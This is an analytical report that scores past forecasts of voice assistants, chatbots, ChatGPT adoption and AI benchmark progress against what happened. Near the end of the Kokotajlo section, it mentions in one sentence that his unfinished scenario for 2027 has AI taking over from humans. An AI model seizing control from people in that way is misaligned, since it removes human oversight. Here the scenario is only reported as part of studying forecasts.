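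Device forecasts therefore aren't always too high. These three cases are a small and uneven test, since all of them involve Microsoft, and Gates and Ballmer were both promoting its products over the alternatives. They do suggest checking whether a device replaces something people already use, as well as how enthusiastic the forecaster is. People were already buying more than a billion phones a year when the iPhone appeared, so a buyer only had to choose it over another phone. To use a headset, most people had to make time for a new activity. Smart glasses are closer to the iPhone in this respect, because many people already wear glasses.

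## Did voice assistants take over searching and shopping as predicted?

Having to buy a device held back headsets, but most people could get a voice assistant without buying anything. Apple put Siri on its phones in 2011, and Google built an assistant into Android phones. Only smart speakers, such as Amazon's Echo with its assistant Alexa, were a separate purchase. Forecasters also predicted that voice assistants would change how people searched the web and shopped. The best-known version of this prediction is that 50% of all searches would be by voice by 2020, but people who quote it usually get the author, subject and date wrong.

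### Where the 50% came from

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, made the original prediction in September 2014. He told a San Francisco meetup that in five years "50 percent of queries will be on speech or images" (VentureBeat, 2014). One in ten of Baidu's queries already came through speech. In *Fast Company* that month, he predicted that "at least 50%" of "all searches" would use speech or images if progress continued at its current rate. Adviso's *No, 2020 will not be the year of voice search* (2019) reproduces the passage.

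The forecast was therefore due in September 2019, and continuing the trend might not have produced 50%. According to Adviso, Baidu's voice search had taken two years to reach 10% of queries. At that pace, it would have reached 35% after another five years, and image search, which had a much smaller share, would have had to supply the other 15 points. Alternatively, the combined share could have reached 50% by growing nearly 40% every year. Neither report includes a calculation by Ng.

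Ng had reasons to expect fast growth in China. In June 2014, 83% of its 632 million internet users went online with a mobile device, and many had never learned to search by typing. Speaking is also often quicker than entering Chinese characters on a phone. These reasons applied much less in countries where most people had used a keyboard for years.

The prediction reached a wider audience in June 2016, when Mary Meeker of the venture capital fund Kleiner Perkins included it in her annual slides on internet trends. Quartz's *Mary Meeker’s 2016 internet trends report* (2016) described it as a prediction about voice or image search by 2020 and credited it to Ng. The library news site infoDOCKET (2016) listed it as a takeaway, but did not name Ng and gave the timeframe as "in five years", which in 2016 meant 2021.

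By November 2016 the prediction no longer mentioned images either. Edit, a British marketing agency, reproduced a tweet from a conference that month that credited the audience measurement firm comScore with predicting that "50% of all searches will be voice searches by 2020". Bizibl's *Just say it* and the polling firm YouGov also attributed this version to comScore, while Cisco's *The voice recognition revolution and screenless searching* (2019) attributed it to unnamed "studies".

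The search software firm SISTRIX traced the references to a comScore presentation on the future of voice but did not find the figure there. In January 2020 Brodie Clark, who works in search engine optimisation (helping websites rank higher in search results), emailed comScore. The firm replied that it had not published the prediction and that Ng had made it. When Clark asked what comScore had done to correct the record, the firm said it explained the matter whenever anyone asked.

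KommandoTech's *41 Voice Search Statistics You Need to Hear in 2026* still lists the figure first among its key statistics, and in the future tense, with half of searches that "will be" by voice by 2020. According to a later entry in the same list, Ng made the forecast in 2014, it included images, and people often misquote it.

### How much searching people did by voice

Search companies rarely publish voice's share of searches, so any score for this prediction is approximate. The most quoted figure is from May 2016, when Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that 20% of searches in its mobile app and on Android phones in the United States were by voice. SISTRIX points out that Google's figure included commands such as "call X" or "set the alarm", which are not searches for information.

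Google published no update in the next three and a half years, which SISTRIX took as a sign that growth had been slow. That is weak evidence, though companies do tend to advertise good numbers. ICS-digital's *Voice Search Won't Take Over by 2020* put the share at about 13% in 2019 "by some estimations", without naming a source.

Surveys are a little better, but they measure how many people use voice rather than how many searches they make with it. SISTRIX surveyed people in Germany, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2017 and November 2019 and found no significant growth in use. In a 2018 survey of 2,000 American mobile users, described by Adviso, 23% used voice search or voice commands at least once a day and 40% never did. If those 40% searched as often as everyone else, the other 60% would have had to speak five in six of their searches for half of all searches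 to be spoken.

Few searches used images. Google said in 2021 that people used Lens, its camera search tool, 3 billion times a month, or about 36 billion times a year. That is less than 2% of the 2 trillion searches a year that Google was already handling in 2016, according to Edit.

If voice made up 13% of searches and images 2%, Ng's forecast was about 3.3 times the actual share. With Google's figure of 20% for voice, which includes commands, it was still about 2.3 times the actual share. If Baidu's 10% is a fair guide to the starting point elsewhere, a forecast of no change would have been closer than Ng's on either figure. The misquoted version, which covered voice alone, was 2.5 to 4 times the actual share.

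In the VentureBeat quotation, Ng did not specify whose queries would change, so he may have meant only Baidu's. In that case the prediction cannot be resolved, because Baidu had not published a recent figure by 2019. SISTRIX noted that Baidu was not the leader in voice search in China.

### Browsing without a screen

The research firm Gartner (2016) predicted that "30 percent of web browsing sessions will be done without a screen" by 2020. It reasoned that devices such as the Echo let people use the web while driving, cooking or exercising, when their hands and eyes are busy.

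That argument shows that people would have more opportunities to go online, but not how often they would take them. If screenless sessions were added to existing ones, as the examples of driving and cooking suggest, people would have needed 43 of them for every 100 sessions with a screen to reach 30% of the total. Gartner gave no starting figure and did not define a browsing session without a screen. SISTRIX traced the forecast to a 2014 Google survey about the habits of people who already used voice search, which could not show how many others would start.

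The prediction clearly failed when measured by share of searches, for which estimates exist. Voice made up perhaps 13% of searches in 2019, and KommandoTech notes that smart speakers still accounted for few of those. Most spoken searches came from phones, which show the results on a screen. The screenless share was therefore well below 13%, and Gartner's forecast was more than double the actual share.

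This prediction also changed as people repeated it. MediaPost's *Gartner Predicts 30% Of Searches Without A Screen In 4 Years* replaced browsing sessions with searches, which are different and easier to count. CMO Australia's *Gartner’s 10 strategic predictions for 2017….and beyond* reports that Gartner, when presenting the set, claimed that 78% of its predictions in earlier years had been accurate. That figure, from Gartner's assessment of its own work, is about twice the success rate that Fye and colleagues found for technology forecasts over similar periods.

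### Counting assistants

In February 2019 Juniper Research, a British market research firm, forecast that 8 billion voice assistants would be in use by 2023, up from 2.5 billion at the end of 2018 (Digital TV News, *Digital Voice Assistants in use to triple to 8 billion by 2023*, 2019). These are assistants on devices, so a person with a phone, a smart speaker and a voice-controlled television can be counted three times.

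Google reported 3 billion active Android devices in 2021, Apple reported 2 billion active devices in early 2023, and Amazon had sold over half a billion Alexa devices by May 2023. These add up to about 5.5 billion, a rough estimate of the number of assistants in use, and Juniper's forecast was about 1.5 times that. The true number could be higher, because Google's total leaves out most Android phones in China, or lower, because some of these devices have no assistant or have it switched off. Juniper's forecast was still closer than a no-change forecast of 2.5 billion, which would have been less than half the estimated total.

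Adobe's *Rethinking Brand Building In The Era Of Voice* (2018) quoted a forecast that 55% of US households would have a smart speaker by 2022. Edison Research's 2022 survey found that about 35% of American adults owned one. The share of households may differ somewhat, but the forecast was too high, at about 1.6 times the survey's figure.

| Forecast | What it measured | Predicted | Best available evidence | Forecast ratio |
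|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ng, 2014 | Searches by voice or image, 2019 | 50% | About 15% | 3.3 |
| Gartner, 2016 | Browsing sessions without a screen, 2020 | 30% | Well below 13% of searches | More than 2.3 |
| Quoted by Adobe, 2018 | US households with a smart speaker, 2022 | 55% | About 35% of adults | 1.6 |
| Juniper, 2019 | Voice assistants in use, 2023 | 8 billion | About 5.5 billion | 1.5 |

The two forecasts of devices came closer than the two forecasts of behaviour. They were made later, but their horizons were similar, at about four and five years against Ng's five and Gartner's four, so horizon length doesn't explain much of the gap. The main reason is that Juniper was mostly forecasting phones. TechCrunch reported that most of the 8 billion assistants would be on smartphones, and that Google's was already on a billion devices in January 2019 because it came with Android. Alexa, which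 mostly ran on speakers that people had to buy separately, was on 100 million. Forecasting the number of assistants therefore mostly required forecasting the number of phones, not how many owners would use the assistant.

Some writers treated the number of devices as the number of users. *Juniper Estimates 3.25 Billion Voice Assistants Are in Use Today* (2019) calculated the figure in its title by working backwards from Juniper's forecast of 8 billion, using the forecast growth rate of 25.4% a year. KommandoTech's list presents the 3.25 billion as a fact about 2019 and adds that over 3 billion people use assistants.

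People used their assistants for a much narrower range of tasks than they used web search for. IAB (2018), the online advertising industry's trade body, listed weather, reminders, directions, music and control of smart devices among the common uses. In the 2018 survey of mobile users, 40% asked for directions, 36% asked funny questions, 35% asked for music and 33% asked for the weather forecast. More than a third used voice in the car, where typing is dangerous. These tasks need a single short answer or action rather than a list of search results.

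### Buying by voice

Shopping usually requires comparing several products, prices and pictures, which is hard to do by ear. According to Marketing Dive, Juniper forecast that voice commerce would exceed $80 billion a year by 2023, but that most of it would be money transfers and digital media such as films and music, with little spent on physical goods. Juniper's analyst said that televisions and smart displays were vital because smart speakers offered no "visual context".

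The $80 billion forecast can't be checked without a matching count of voice purchases and transfers, and its definition is so broad that a large total would not show that people had started to shop by voice. Adobe's article went further than Juniper, predicting that consumers would "no longer seek out products on their own" and would rely on assistants to find and recommend them. It gave no date for this change, which had not happened by 2022, the year of the article's smart speaker forecast.

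Gartner (2017) predicted that brands that redesigned their websites early for visual and voice search would increase their digital commerce revenue by 30% by 2021. Even good sales data could not show whether Gartner was right, because online sales grew for many reasons, including the pandemic, and the prediction included no comparison with similar brands that did not redesign their sites.

Survey figures on voice shopping look high. KommandoTech quotes a forecast that the share of people ordering things such as groceries and takeaways through an in-car assistant would rise from 45% in 2019 to 72% by 2022. It also reports that only 49% of drivers used an in-car assistant at all in 2019, so even if the 45% refers only to those users, more than one driver in five would have been ordering this way already. That seems implausible, because Adviso found that almost nobody did so through Alexa, the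 assistant made by the largest online shop in the United States.

The survey questions may explain part of the difference. People used assistants much more to prepare for shopping than to pay. A consumer survey by the consultancy PwC, which KommandoTech also summarises, found that 31% of assistant users had used one for groceries, but some may only have added items to a list. In a Microsoft survey, 39% had made a shopping list by voice and 26% had added items to a shopping cart. Only 3% of PwC's respondents had bought clothes with an assistant, and none had bought travel. 24% preferred voice to other ways of shopping online.

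### A bet between AI researchers

Few people who made predictions about voice technology agreed beforehand on how to settle them. An exception was a bet between Chris Welty, a Google researcher, and Lora Aroyo, another AI researcher, on whether voice interfaces would become the standard. It was the first bet in a column that Welty ran with two colleagues for *AI Magazine*, the journal of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence.

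Welty, Paritosh and Bollacker, in *Betting on bets* (2021), described how the column would judge such bets. They would count the papers at major AI conferences that supported each side and use the proportions as a measure of the research community's view. The two people betting would not decide the result, but the method measures researchers' views, which could come to favour voice while the public went on typing.

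The bet has no published result, and the column's page on the AAAI website listed none in July 2026. By 2021, Welty and colleagues had persuaded researchers to make only three full bets, and nobody had challenged the ten predictions they published alongside the first bet. They suspected that people disliked a 50% chance of being publicly wrong.

### Wrong or early?

The best argument that the predictions were early is that the assistants of 2014 to 2020 were too limited to do what forecasters expected. They turned speech into text, matched it to a set of known requests and often failed on anything else. Companies have since rebuilt them on language models, which can handle open questions and follow-ups. OpenAI added spoken conversation to ChatGPT in 2023, and Amazon introduced Alexa+ in 2025. Apple announced a more capable Siri in 2024, postponed its main features, and said in January 2026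 that Google's Gemini models would help power it.

Fortune (2026) reported in July that voice models were "having a moment". Alex Smola, a former Amazon scientist who founded the voice company Boson AI, told the magazine that they were finally good enough for the next leap in how people interact with machines. Smola was about to release a voice model, so he had an interest in promoting the technology. If he is right, it became good enough almost seven years after Ng's deadline.

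But earlier improvements in the technology had not changed habits much. Speech recognition accuracy rose from about 70% to about 90% in the five years to 2016, according to Quartz's summary of Meeker's slides, yet SISTRIX found no significant growth in use between 2017 and 2019. Typing also has advantages that do not depend on the assistant's quality, since other people can overhear a spoken question and most people can skim a page of results faster than they can listen to it.

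Amazon said in early 2026 that people talked to Alexa+, its new assistant, two to three times as much as to the old Alexa and shopped with it three times as much. But hardly anyone bought things through the old Alexa, so tripling that would still leave voice with a tiny share of online shopping. The first people to try Alexa+ may also have been the keenest users, which could have inflated the figures.

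Ng's prediction did not come true by its deadline, and it is too soon to call it merely early, because there is no good evidence yet that voice and images will ever account for half of searches. Anyone judging the prediction later will also have to decide what counts as a search, because many people now ask chatbots their questions, usually by typing. A spoken question to ChatGPT fits the spirit of Ng's forecast but would not appear in any search engine's count.

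## Did chatbots spread as fast as predicted?

A chatbot is a program that people converse with in ordinary language, usually by typing. The best-known predictions about chatbots come from two periods. Between 2011 and 2018, forecasters predicted what chatbots would be doing by 2020, and mostly expected too much. In 2021, when chatbots were still poor, a few writers predicted what AI would be like in 2026, and the most detailed of these predictions underestimated the number of users.

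### The predictions for 2020

In a brochure for a 2011 conference, Gartner predicted that by 2020 customers would manage 85% of their relationships with a company "without interacting with a human", as Digital Leadership Associates quoted it seven years later. The prediction covered nine years rather than five, but marketers kept repeating the figure as 2020 approached. Its meaning had changed within months. The Mighty Copywriter's *In the Year 2020* (May 2011) claimed that corporate buyers would manage 85% of their dealings with suppliers without once talking to a salesperson.

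Whether Gartner was right depends on what counts as managing a relationship. If every online balance check counts, a bank customer who makes 17 of them and phones three times has managed 85% of the relationship without a human. By that measure, the prediction may already have been true for some companies when Gartner made it.

Gartner's 85% forecast looks much worse as a prediction about customer service. Gartner (2015) estimated that nearly 60% of service interactions needed a human agent in 2014, and expected that share to fall to a third by 2017. The same proportional fall over the next three years would have left about 18% in 2020, which is roughly consistent with the 85% forecast. But in a survey Gartner published in 2019, only 9% of customers said they had solved their problem entirely through self-service. The two measures differ, because a customer who searches a website and then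 phones has had one interaction without a human and one with. If nothing had changed since 2014, the forecast was about twice the actual share of interactions without a human, and it was about nine times the share in the 2019 survey.

Another Gartner prediction had a shorter horizon of about four years. At its October 2016 conference, the firm said that by 2020 the average person would talk to bots more often than to their spouse, according to TechCentral.ie's *By 2020, you'll talk more to machines than a spouse*. Gartner's official list of ten predictions from the conference does not include this claim, and the corresponding item is a forecast that 30% of browsing sessions would happen without a screen. The claim did come from Gartner, though, since one of its research directors repeated it at a later event, according to CIO's *Bots, AR and digital giants*.

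The prediction was wrong. Gartner tied it to the spread of voice assistants, which most people did not use every day. It would probably have failed in 2025 too, even among users of ChatGPT, a much better chatbot. TechRadar's *Google should be worried* reported that ChatGPT received 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025. With about 700 million weekly users, that is fewer than four messages per user per day, or perhaps one conversation.

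Gartner also expected bots to replace mobile apps. In 2016 it predicted that 20% of brands would abandon their apps by 2019, and its analyst Daryl Plummer told the conference that "we're in the post-app era". At the time, Plummer expected companies to move to mobile websites, but by 2018 Gartner was describing a move to bots inside messaging services such as Facebook Messenger and WeChat, according to ITPro's *Gartner: 25% of customer service operations will use chatbots by 2020*. In its 2017 list, Gartner predicted that by 2021 more than half of enterprises would spend more each year on bots than on mobile apps. Nobody has published the counts needed to check either prediction. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Facebook were also promoting bots as an alternative to apps in 2016, but their claims can't be checked because they set no date for the change.

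Gartner did better when it predicted what companies would install. Gartner (2018) forecast that 25% of customer service operations would have integrated chatbots or virtual assistants across their channels by 2020, up from less than 2% in 2017. In a 2022 Gartner survey, 54% of respondents used some kind of chatbot with customers. The survey came two years after the forecast date and used a looser definition, but its result makes 25% in 2020 plausible. Customers did not necessarily rely on the chatbots that companies installed. Also in 2022, Gartner predicted that chatbots would become the main customer service channel for about a quarter of organisations by 2027, which implies that they were not yet the main channel for most of the companies that had them.

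### Why the scripted bots failed

The bots of 2016 worked in one of two ways. A scripted bot offered a fixed set of choices, usually as buttons, and each choice led to another set. It rarely misunderstood anyone, but it was much like the telephone menus that Digital Leadership Associates complained about, where none of the options is what the caller wants.

An intent-matching bot let people type freely. Its developers listed things a customer might want, called intents, such as "track my order" or "change my address", and wrote several sample phrases for each. When a message arrived, the software picked the closest intent, looked for details such as an order number, and sent a prewritten reply. It could not answer questions that weren't on the list.

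Small error rates compound quickly in such a system. Suppose a bot's list covers what 70% of customers want, a typical request takes four exchanges, and the software interprets each message correctly 95% of the time. The chance that a customer gets to the end is 0.70 × 0.95⁴, or about 57%. The other 43% have lost time and must start again with a person. Adding more intents helps less and less, because each new one covers a rarer request. It can also make mistakes more common, since the software must distinguish between similar intents such as "cancel my order" and "cancel my subscription".

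Real bots did worse than this invented one. In early 2017 the news site The Information reported that Facebook's Messenger bots could handle only about 30% of requests without a human. People also couldn't tell from an empty text box what a bot could do, whereas an app shows its functions on the screen.

A language model, by contrast, writes a new reply to whatever the person types and takes the earlier conversation into account, so developers don't need to foresee each request. It can still be wrong, but it usually has something to offer. *2017 AI/ML Transformed*, a personal website that scores Gartner's old predictions, gives 3 out of 5 to the 2017 forecast that chatbots would make computers adapt to people instead of the reverse. It marks the forecast down because Gartner expected the existing bots to improve gradually, but ChatGPT replaced that whole approach. That seems a little harsh,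 because the forecast was about what computers would do for people, not how engineers would build them. But the method matters when judging the date, since improving the old bots probably wouldn't have made computers adapt to people.

### Altman on legal documents and medical advice

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, predicted in his March 2021 essay "Moore's Law for Everything" that within five years "computer programs that can think" would be reading legal documents and giving medical advice. He added that within a decade they would do assembly-line work and perhaps become companions. The Walrus quotes both predictions.

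The five-year prediction was about what the technology would be able to do, and it came true. By March 2026, anyone could upload a contract to a chatbot and ask what it meant, or describe symptoms and get advice. Use was also widespread. OpenAI said in January 2026 that more than 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health and wellness.

*Sam Altman*, an entry on Boys Who Cried AI, an anonymous website that collects failed AI predictions, calls the sentence incorrect because no AI system did these things reliably at a professional standard without human oversight. Altman did not promise that AI would meet that standard or work without oversight. The entry also faults him because no system worked on assembly lines or served as a general companion, though he gave those until 2031. It puts the deadline for the first part in 2025, a year too early.

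A sceptic could more reasonably object to the words "that can think". People who deny that language models think could say that no such program exists, and the prediction's accuracy would then depend on a philosophical question that can't be settled by waiting. The rest of the sentence is fairly easy to judge. It was also a risky prediction in 2021, when the best public language model, GPT-3, was less than a year old and often produced nonsense. On Arb's scale it would earn full marks for correctness and a difficulty of 3 or 4, which gives a score of 6 or 8 out of 10.

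### "What 2026 looks like"

*What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021) contains a much longer set of predictions. Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, posted the essay on 6 August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. He wrote an account of 2022, then wrote 2023 as if that account had come true, and continued this way to 2026. He expected the real world to diverge quickly from the story, and challenged critics to produce an equally detailed one from 2021 that had done better.

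In February 2025 a reader picked out 35 claims about 2022 to 2024 and graded them on Arb's scale, from 0 (wrong) to 2 (right).

| Year described | Right | Partly right or unclear | Wrong | Average mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 1.67 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1.40 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 1.13 |
| All three | 19 | 9 | 7 | 1.34 |

The grader published an average of 1.43 out of 2, slightly higher than these counts give, and printed totals of 8 and 6 where the rows add up to 9 and 7. Either average is good, though predictions were less accurate the further ahead they looked. When the grader multiplied the scores by difficulty, the average was 3.37 out of 10, compared with 2.50 for Asimov. The grader called that comparison somewhat unfair because Asimov was predicting an average of 36 years ahead.

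Of the claims, 54% were fully right, which is also higher than the 38% that Fye and colleagues found for technology forecasts one to five years ahead. But the grading was much less rigorous. The grader spent about an hour on the task, relied mostly on intuition, and counted statements such as "The hype is building" as predictions. Some marks changed after feedback from a forecaster working with Kokotajlo. The 35 claims are also far from independent, since each year of the story builds on the one before.

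The grades also depend on who gives them. The grader counted Kokotajlo's claim that 2024 would bring no substantially bigger models among his most impressive predictions. But Collier (2026) pointed out to Kokotajlo that companies had trained some bigger models that year, and he agreed (*Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*). Scott Alexander wrote in *Introducing AI 2027*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, that Kokotajlo "got it all right", before listing exceptions. Alexander had just worked with him on AI 2027, a later scenario about the next few years of AI.

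In the interview with Collier, Kokotajlo reviewed his essay. He was most pleased with its predictions about agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps. He had predicted that by 2025 developers would care less about making models bigger than about making them run for longer before answering, in arrangements he called "bureaucracies", where several copies check and call on one another. He had also predicted that in 2026 AI assistants would finally work for serious economic tasks. Both predictions were right, as was his claim that revenue in 2023 would be high enough to recoup training costs within about a year.

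Kokotajlo said he started from what GPT-3 could already do and kept asking what the obvious next step was. A model that predicts text can be trained to hold a conversation, a model that holds a conversation can write notes to itself while working on a problem, and several such models can work together. He thought he had been somewhat lucky with the exact years.

Kokotajlo wrongly expected developers to train language models on games such as Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, and to sell assistants that played video games with their owners. Companies trained agents on coding, mathematics and web research instead. Processing a game's images is expensive and would bring in little extra revenue, and Kokotajlo said he should have made that calculation.

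Kokotajlo's largest miss concerned propaganda. The essay predicted that political campaigns and governments would use AI to shift opinions on a huge scale, and that by 2026 the internet would have split into territories with separate ideologies and even separate software. Kokotajlo told Collier that he had "basically missed this". He had expected technology companies to keep moderating political speech more and more, as they did in the late 2010s, but several of them later reversed course. He also noted that the people who run networks of fake accounts don't publish their results, so the effect of AI propaganda could be larger than it looks. Even so, the predicted split into separate software did not happen.

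He also overestimated how quickly companies could build chip factories, predicting that "lots of new fabs" would ease the chip shortage in 2024. The grader found seven new factories from 2022 to 2024. Three seemed able to make chips relevant to AI, and none could make the most advanced kind.

This record is impressive, but Kokotajlo's essay is famous largely because so much of it came true. Nobody has collected the other detailed AI forecasts of 2021 and graded them in the same way, so its success doesn't show how often such forecasts come true. The prediction for 2027 is also still unresolved. In a later note on *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo wrote that his unfinished chapter on that year had AI taking over from humans.

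### How many people use chatbots

Kokotajlo predicted that "hundreds of millions of people" would talk regularly to chatbots in 2026. ChatGPT alone has passed that number. *출시 3년8개월만에…오픈AI, 활성이용자 10억명 달성* (문, 2026) gives most of the dates up to July 2026, and OpenAI's later announcements give the rest.

| Date | Weekly users of ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| November 2022 | Launch |
| November 2023 | 100 million |
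| August 2024 | 200 million |
| October 2025 | 800 million |
| February 2026 | 900 million |
| July 2026 | 1 billion |
| September 2026 | 1.2 billion |
| December 2026 | More than 1.2 billion |

About one person in seven worldwide now uses ChatGPT each week. More than 100 million people pay for it, twice the number of consumer subscribers OpenAI reported in February, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. Google's Gemini had 950 million monthly users in July, but the two counts can't be added because many people use both chatbots and a monthly count is always higher than a weekly one. Kokotajlo told Collier that the number of chatbot users was "already billions". The published figures support just over one billion, though the total across all chatbots could be higher.

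If "hundreds of millions" means anything from 200 to 900 million, his forecast ratio is between 0.17 and 0.75. Even the low end was more accurate than a forecast based on the trend at the time. When he wrote, China had about 10 million active chatbot users and a chatbot market of $420 million a year. The world market was about $2 billion, and analysts expected it to grow by 30% a year. If users were spread in proportion to revenue, there were about 48 million worldwide, and growth of 30% a year would have taken them to about 180 million in 2026.

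He was more clearly wrong about 2024, when he expected growth to slow because the people who enjoyed talking to chatbots would be "mostly captured already". ChatGPT's weekly users doubled in the nine months to August 2024 and have since grown sixfold.

OpenAI made the opposite error over a shorter period. It expected to reach a billion weekly users by about the end of 2025 but got there seven months late, according to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone*, which cites a user backlash against GPT-5 and stronger competition. Even so, ChatGPT reached a billion in three years and eight months. Facebook took eight and a half years, as calculated in The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*.

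Growth may have slowed again. OpenAI's head of consumer products, Adam Fry, said on 2 November that ChatGPT was adding about 100 million weekly users every 30 days. But ПРАЙМ's *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (2026) reported that OpenAI had already announced 1.2 billion on 29 September. At Fry's pace, the total would have reached about 1.4 billion by early December. Rounding could hide some growth, but probably not 200 million people.

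### Did chatbots take a quarter of search?

In February 2024 Gartner predicted that traditional search volume would fall by 25% by 2026, only about two years later, as people turned to chatbots and other virtual agents. Gartner was right about the cause, since people now look up a great deal with chatbots. In a study of 1.5 million ChatGPT conversations described by Tech Digest, the share in which people sought information rose from 14% to 24% in the year to July 2025.

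But search did not shrink. Graphite, a firm that helps websites attract visitors from search, found no fall in search or in Google's part of it. It also found that searches on search engines and chatbots together rose by 26% worldwide between 2024 and 2025, with ChatGPT accounting for 20% of the total. The other 80% equals about 101% of the combined total for 2024, so the number of searches on search engines did not fall. Graphite has a commercial interest in the health of search, but the gap between no fall and a 25% fall is too wide for that to explain.

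However, the Digital 2026 report found that the number of people using conventional search engines was declining, according to The Independent's *AI apps top 1 billion users as ChatGPT overtakes X* (2025). The number of searches could still hold steady if the remaining users search more.

According to DoNews' *ChatGPT周活跃用户达12亿，搜索量达谷歌五分之一*, Fry said that ChatGPT handled about a fifth as many search-type queries as Google, counting only questions that made it look something up on the web. Even if all of those queries would otherwise have gone to Google, Google's volume would have been 1.2 times what it is now, so it has lost about 17% of its potential volume, less than the quarter Gartner predicted. Complete figures for 2026 are not yet available, but search volume would have had to fall steeply this year for Gartner to be right.

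Much of the new chatbot use seems to have added to the total number of questions people ask. Gartner had assumed that this total was fixed, so each question put to a chatbot would mean one fewer for a search engine.

### Too high for 2020, too low for 2026

Forecasters in the 2010s had good evidence that companies wanted chatbots, since a chatbot costs less than an employee, and that customers had the phones to use them. They had little evidence that chatbots could answer unexpected questions, but assumed this would soon be possible. Adoption stayed low because chatbots couldn't do this until about two years after the forecasters' deadline.

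By 2021, the record of disappointing bots suggested that chatbots would spread slowly, but forecasts that extended user numbers from that period reflected demand for a poor product. Kokotajlo mostly avoided this mistake by starting from what the technology would be able to do, though his claims about capabilities were better than his claims about users. He still expected the chatbots of 2024 to be mainly entertainment for a certain kind of person. In the study that Tech Digest described, seeking information, practical guidance and writing made up 77% of ChatGPT conversations, and far more people need help with these tasks than want a program to chat with.

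Low cost also helped chatbots spread. Most people use the free version of ChatGPT on a phone or computer they already own, so they could start the day it became useful. People had to buy headsets and smart speakers first. The number of people who use a product like ChatGPT before it works well is a poor guide to how many will use it afterwards, so forecasting its adoption means forecasting when it will start to work.

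The predictions for 2020 were wrong about more than timing. People did start talking to chatbots in enormous numbers, but mostly for their own purposes, while the 85% prediction was about dealing with companies. The prediction comparing chatbots with spouses would be wrong even with a 2026 deadline, since most of the world's people still don't use ChatGPT in a given week.

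## How well did forecasters foresee what AI models would be able to do?

Kokotajlo wrote most of his 2021 forecasts as sentences in a story, so a grader had to interpret them. Other forecasters have predicted numbers, usually scores on a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems that researchers use to compare AI models. These forecasts are easy to check because the best published score on a given date is on record. Most look only one to three years ahead, which should make them easier to get right than five-year predictions.

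### Competition mathematics in 2021

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, paid for a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. One question was about MATH, a benchmark of 12,500 problems from school mathematics competitions that he and colleagues had just published. The best model at the time solved about 7% of them. The forecasters' combined prediction was that the best model would solve 12.7% in June 2022 and about 52% in June 2025. The 2025 figure surprised Steinhardt, who wrote that a system that solved more than half the problems would impress him.

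*AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022) reported the first year's outcome. By June 2022, Google's model Minerva had solved 50.3% of the problems, nearly the score that forecasters had expected for 2025. The forecast ratio was 0.25, hardly better than the 0.14 for a no-change forecast.

MATH was only a few months old, so the forecasters had no trend in scores to extrapolate. Minerva's developers also combined methods in a way that no earlier MATH score reflected. They trained a large language model further on scientific papers and mathematical web pages, had it write out its working, and took the most common answer from many attempts.

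Forecasts for the contest's other three benchmarks were more accurate. Models scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, against a forecast of 57.1%. They did slightly better than forecast at recognising actions in videos, and slightly worse at classifying images altered to fool them (66.6% against a forecast of 70.4%).

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit group, ran a much larger exercise in 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It brought together 169 people to forecast threats to humanity. Some were experts in a relevant field, and others were superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate probability forecasts in tournaments. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had an outcome, and four of those measured AI progress directly. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get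 right and wrong*, the participants gave these probabilities to what happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| The score AI reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score AI reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score AI reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
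| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On the olympiad question, the superforecasters' estimate of 2.3% has a Brier score of 0.95, close to the worst possible, and the experts' 8.6% scores 0.84. A single error could be bad luck, but all four were in the same direction. However, the four estimates, like Kurzweil's predictions, were not independent.

Forecasters in the same tournament made the opposite error on climate technology, overestimating progress. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters' median forecast was 32 times that amount (0.32 million tonnes), and the experts' was 60 times (0.60 million).

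Domain experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology. This made the experts more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology, including hydrogen. One likely reason for the difference between the fields is that a better AI model can raise a benchmark score as soon as it is finished, whereas capturing carbon dioxide requires financing and building a plant.

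Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, and both groups did far better than the public. But individual participants did no better than a no-change forecast or a simple trend extrapolation. Those methods suited many of the questions, which were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. A no-change forecast would have done badly on the AI benchmarks, where scores rose quickly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal. The Forecasting Research Institute found weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change forecast and no evidence that they beat the trend extrapolation.

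### A survey of people who expected fast progress

Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest invited people to forecast what AI would do by the end of 2025. Most of the 421 participants came through its posts on X and its newsletter. According to the research group Epoch AI, which analysed the results with AI Digest, 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, and most of those had five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

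| What they forecast for the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine learning problems, where 1 is a human expert's score | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software faults | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: tasks from professional hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
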